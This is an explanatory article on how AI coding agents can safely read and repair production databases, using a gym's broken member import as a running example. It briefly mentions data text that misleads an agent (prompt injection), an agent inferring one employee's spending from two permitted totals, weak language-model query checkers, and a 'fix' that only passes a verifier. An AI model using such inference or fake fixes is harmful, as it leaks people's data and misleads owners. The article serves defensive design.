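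Once the agent has read a row, the row is in the model's context (the text the model processes) and therefore on the servers of the company that runs the model. It may also appear in the reply and the saved conversation. The agent might copy the faulty line into a test file to make the test realistic. Because Replit's code history is append-only, deleting that file later would leave the member's details in earlier versions of the project. Text in the data, such as a customer's message, may also mislead the agent. Supabase's *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* ranks this as the main concern, even in read-only mode.

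Narrower access would reduce the exposure. In PostgreSQL, a developer can create a *view*, a saved query that behaves like a table, and have it show only each line's number and whether its date is empty. An agent limited to that view could find line 31,882 without seeing anybody's name. Replit's database instructions do not include any way to limit the agent to particular tables or columns.

Hiding individual rows is not always enough either. *Agentic Data Environments* (Ang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) separates "state safety", which concerns what an agent changes, from "data safety", which concerns where information goes. The paper describes an agent that may see only totals and asks for a department's travel expenses, then for the same total without one employee. If the answers are $48,200 and $45,900, that employee spent $2,300, although each query obeyed the rule.

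They propose that the database enforce rules about which results may come from which records. On a standard set of queries in five database systems, such checks added almost no running time. Asking a language model to judge each query worked badly. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored only 0.4 out of 1 on a measure that combines missed violations with false alarms, even though the rule was trivial. But checking each query separately would still allow the two totals. Catching those requires tracking information across everything the agent does, including its code and files, which Ang and her colleagues leave as an open research problem.

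The agent also has to test its fix somewhere other than the replica, because the import writes member records and the replica rejects every write.

### Masked and synthetic copies

*Synthetic* data is invented, while *masked* data is real data with the identifying details replaced. *How enterprises should separate development and production for vibe-coded apps* (Emeni, 2026) recommends synthetic data by default. If a test needs data that closely resembles production data, the article allows a copy only through an approved process that reduces it to what the test needs, masks it, restricts access and records where it came from. The article is on the blog of Northflank, which sells hosting with separate environments, but the advice is sound for anyone holding personal data.

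The difficulty is that masking can remove the fault along with the person.

| Version of the faulty line | Joining date | Result of the import |
|---|---|---|
| Real | Empty text | Stops with an error |
| Masked, with a random date in every line | 17 August 2021 | Succeeds, so the fault has disappeared |
| Masked, with real dates shifted and blanks left alone | Empty text | Stops with an error |
| Synthetic, with the date set to `null` | `null` | Succeeds, with the wrong date of 1 January 1970 |

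Good masking therefore keeps oddities such as blanks, strange spellings and duplicates. This makes the masked data less private, because unusual records are easier to recognise, and a postcode and date of birth together can identify somebody whose name has been removed. Copying fewer records helps with privacy, but the copy will probably miss the fault. A random sample of 1,000 of the gym's 40,000 lines would include the faulty one only 2.5% of the time.

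Fresh test copies of a database now take little time and storage to make. FN2's *A Disposable Postgres for Ephemeral Dev Environments in 300 ms* describes a company where 20 to 50 agents may be working at once. The company's test versions of its app used to share one database, so previewing a branch that changed the schema would break the others. Now each branch gets its own PostgreSQL database in about 300 milliseconds, and nine of these databases together take up 454 MB.

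Much of the speed comes from shutting the original database down cleanly before copying it, so that the copy doesn't have to replay the recent log before it accepts connections. If the copying service fails, the company creates no preview, because silently falling back to the shared database would bring back the old problem.

FN2 copies a test database of about 300 MB rather than live data. Every night it exports that database and rebuilds the master copy, which takes 27 seconds. The author notes that the export would be a convenient place to remove sensitive details. A larger business could mask live data during the export, though the rebuild takes longer as the database grows.

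### A branch of production as a workplace

The agent could run the import on a database branch of the gym's live data, see it fail on line 31,882, correct the code and run it again on all 40,000 lines. It could then delete the branch. The owner would publish only the corrected code, so the data on the branch would never have to return to production.

Branches also help with faults that began long before anyone noticed them. *BranchBench* (Ang, Durand and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent investigating orders whose recorded number of items is wrong because of one of the last 1,000 transactions. The agent branches from a past state known to be good, replays the first 500 transactions and finds the error. It discards that branch, replays 250 on a new one, and keeps halving the range until it isolates transaction 372. This takes about ten branches, since $2^{10}=1{,}024$, and never puts the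 live database at risk.

A branch exposes at least as much personal data as a replica. That data includes real email addresses, so the agent's workspace still needs test keys for outside services, even though the branch is disposable.

Tagliabue and Greco (2025) think this arrangement makes production data safe for agents. They work at Bauplan, which makes a *lakehouse*, a system for storing and analysing large datasets. *Safe, Untrusted, "Proof-Carrying" AI Agents* describes their agent, which repairs data pipelines, the programs that turn raw tables into finished ones. On each run, the agent reads production tables but writes to a branch. A *verifier*, a function the data's owner supplies, has to approve the result before it goes to production, and the owner can also reserve that last step for a person.

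They tested this on a simulated fault, in which two software packages had become incompatible. Success rates varied greatly between models, but the system suffered no disruption even when a weaker model, GPT-5-mini, failed. The vendor's own researchers ran the test on a single kind of fault, and they present it as a feasibility test. The design still gives good reason to expect that failed repairs will stay on the branch.

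Repairs that only look successful are harder to catch. If the gym's agent filled the blank joining date with today's date, the import would finish and a verifier that counted members would approve it, but the member would lose years of loyalty discounts. Tagliabue and Greco claim only that agents are no more able than humans to push silent bugs to production, and whether that holds depends heavily on how good the verifier is.

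Their answer on confidentiality is weaker. They argue that agents cannot reach data they shouldn't, because the platform controls every read and the pipeline code has no internet access. But the agent can query tables to explore the data, and it runs on models from companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, so any rows it retrieves would presumably reach those companies.

### Combining a branch with data that has moved on

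Sometimes the agent's task is to change the data itself, and then somebody has to move the changes from the branch to the live database. Suppose the agent branches the gym's database at 10:00 to put every phone number into international format, and finishes at noon. The gym has stayed open, so replacing the live database with the branch would erase every change that members and staff made in those two hours.

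A *three-way merge* avoids this by comparing each row in the live database and the branch with that row as it was when the branch was created.

| Member | Live at 10:00 | Live at noon | Branch at noon | Three-way merge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asha | 212 555 0100 | 212 555 0100 | +1 212 555 0100 | Takes the branch's version |
| Ben | 212 555 0101 | 212 555 0199 | +1 212 555 0101 | Conflict |
| Carla | Not yet a member | 212 555 0102 | Not present | Keeps Carla |
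| Dev | 212 555 0103 | Has left the gym | +1 212 555 0103 | Conflict |

In *Git4Data*, Gou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) add this kind of merge to MatrixOne, a cloud database. When rows conflict, the user can choose `FAIL` to stop the merge, `SKIP` to keep the live row or `ACCEPT` to take the branch's row. Here `SKIP` is the right choice because `ACCEPT` would bring back Ben's old number and probably Dev's membership. The agent can reformat Ben's new number later.

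The system compares whole rows, so Ben's row would also conflict if he had changed only his email address, and `ACCEPT` would then undo that change. A merge can also go wrong without any conflict. Suppose a class has 20 places and 19 bookings. On the branch, the agent adds somebody from the waiting list while a member books the last place on the live site. These are different rows, so the merge keeps both, and the class has 21 people. Gou and colleagues list this type of problem as unsolved, along with merging branches whose schemas have diverged.

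The reported speeds are impressive, though they come from the developers' tests of their own system. Branching a 100 GB table took 0.2 seconds and 314 KB of storage, compared with 115 seconds and 34 GB for a full copy. Merging 1,000 changed rows took 0.35 seconds, while equivalent hand-written SQL took more than five minutes. The tests measured how fast the merges ran, and they resolved conflicts with `ACCEPT`, so they show little about whether an owner would have been happy with the merged data.

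Other designs try to make merging easier or avoid it:

- *Zeta-Lite* (2026) describes a database that runs in a web browser and lets an agent *rebase* a branch, which moves its starting point to the latest main data. The agent can then see what has changed without starting again, but any writes after the last rebase can still conflict.
- Wang and Zheng (2026), in *Fork, Explore, Commit*, give each agent an isolated copy of its files. The first agent to commit its work wins, and the system invalidates the competing copies. This suits several attempts at one task. It would be a poor rule for a live database, where customers commit changes all day and the agent would nearly always lose.

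Keeping branches short-lived helps more than either. If the gym's members change ten records an hour and the agent is editing every row, a two-hour branch will have about 20 conflicts and a five-minute branch about one. Better still, the agent can use the branch to develop one SQL command that reformats any phone number, and somebody can run that command on the live database. It would format both Ben's new number and Carla's, with nothing to merge. This doesn't work if the agent has to judge each record separately, for example when deciding whether two similar member records are duplicates.

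Replit's production databases run on Neon, which *BranchBench* reports can branch but cannot merge. The paper tested six ways of branching a database, and none completed all five simulated agent workloads within two hours. Neon's hosted service allowed only 20 live branches at once. It was 25 times slower than Dolt at creating branches, while Dolt's reads were between 5 and 4,000 times slower as branches and changes accumulated. These limits matter more for fleets of agents than for someone running one. The benchmark assumes that nobody else is using the database, so it does not test merging into a busy one.

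Demand for database branches is growing. *Supporting Our AI Overlords* (Liu, Ponnapalli and colleagues, 2025) reports that agents at Neon created 20 times as many branches as people did and performed 50 times as many rollbacks. This suggests that agents mostly use branches to try things and then discard them, so those branches never need merging.

### Temporary access that a person approves

The gym's faulty record still lacks a date, and no copy of the database contains the right one, so the owner has to ask the member. If the member says 2 May 2014, the owner can enter that date by hand in Replit's Database tool, and the agent needs no access. This is clearly the best method for a single record.

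With 300 such records, the owner might want the agent to make the changes. A person can approve each command instead of giving the agent a password:

```sql
UPDATE member_upload SET joined = '2014-05-02'
WHERE id = 31882 AND joined = '';
```

If each line has its own `id`, this changes at most one line, and it changes nothing if somebody has already filled in the date. An owner who knows no SQL can still check the line number and date against a list. But an owner with 300 commands to approve may stop reading them, as can happen with routine migrations.

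The alternative is an account that works for a limited time. In PostgreSQL, the owner could create one like this:

```sql
CREATE ROLE repair_agent LOGIN PASSWORD 'PASSWORD'
  VALID UNTIL '2026-12-01 15:00+00';
GRANT SELECT (id, joined), UPDATE (joined)
  ON member_upload TO repair_agent;
```

With only these privileges, the agent could not delete a line or read a phone number, but it could still set all 40,000 joining dates to the same day. The time limit applies only to the password, so a connection that the agent opened at 14:59 would keep working after 15:00 until somebody closed it. The owner should take a backup first and remove the account afterwards.

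Most owners who need this will not know how to write those commands. They may instead paste the full production password into the workspace, meaning to remove it after an hour, and then forget. Emeni recommends granting production access separately to each person and each machine account, so that an owner can withdraw an agent's access without affecting anyone else. A platform such as Replit could do this for its customers by issuing a narrow credential that expires and automatically closing its connections.

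### Whether to connect an agent to production at all

Some companies would not allow any of this access. Supabase tells customers to "never connect the MCP server to production data", because it designed the server only for development and testing. The argument for such a rule is that it is easy to understand and check, exceptions tend to outlast the emergency that justified them, and a disclosure cannot be undone. Supabase says no customer has reported a data leak through the server, so its rule is a precaution.

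Those who favour access reply that somebody has to look at the data to maintain a live system. A large company can keep agents out because its engineers will investigate instead, but the gym owner has no engineers. A strict ban may mean that the owner's import stays broken or that the production password ends up in the workspace. Giving the agent a read replica is much safer than exposing the password.

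Tagliabue, Bianchi and Greco (2025), in *Trustworthy AI in the Agentic Lakehouse*, accept that most enterprises do not trust agents with production data, and argue that better infrastructure has to come before that trust. Their company sells such infrastructure, but the argument is reasonable for data integrity, because a branch with a controlled merge can protect live records from an untrusted agent's changes. This setup does much less for confidentiality, so the remaining disagreement is mostly about whether agents should be allowed to read production data.

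How much real data an agent can read should depend on what the records contain. Replit's replica seems a sensible default for a shop's stock list or a gym's class timetable. For an app with medical or legal cases, the owner should be able to turn the replica off or limit the agent to database views without personal details. Replit's database instructions describe neither option.
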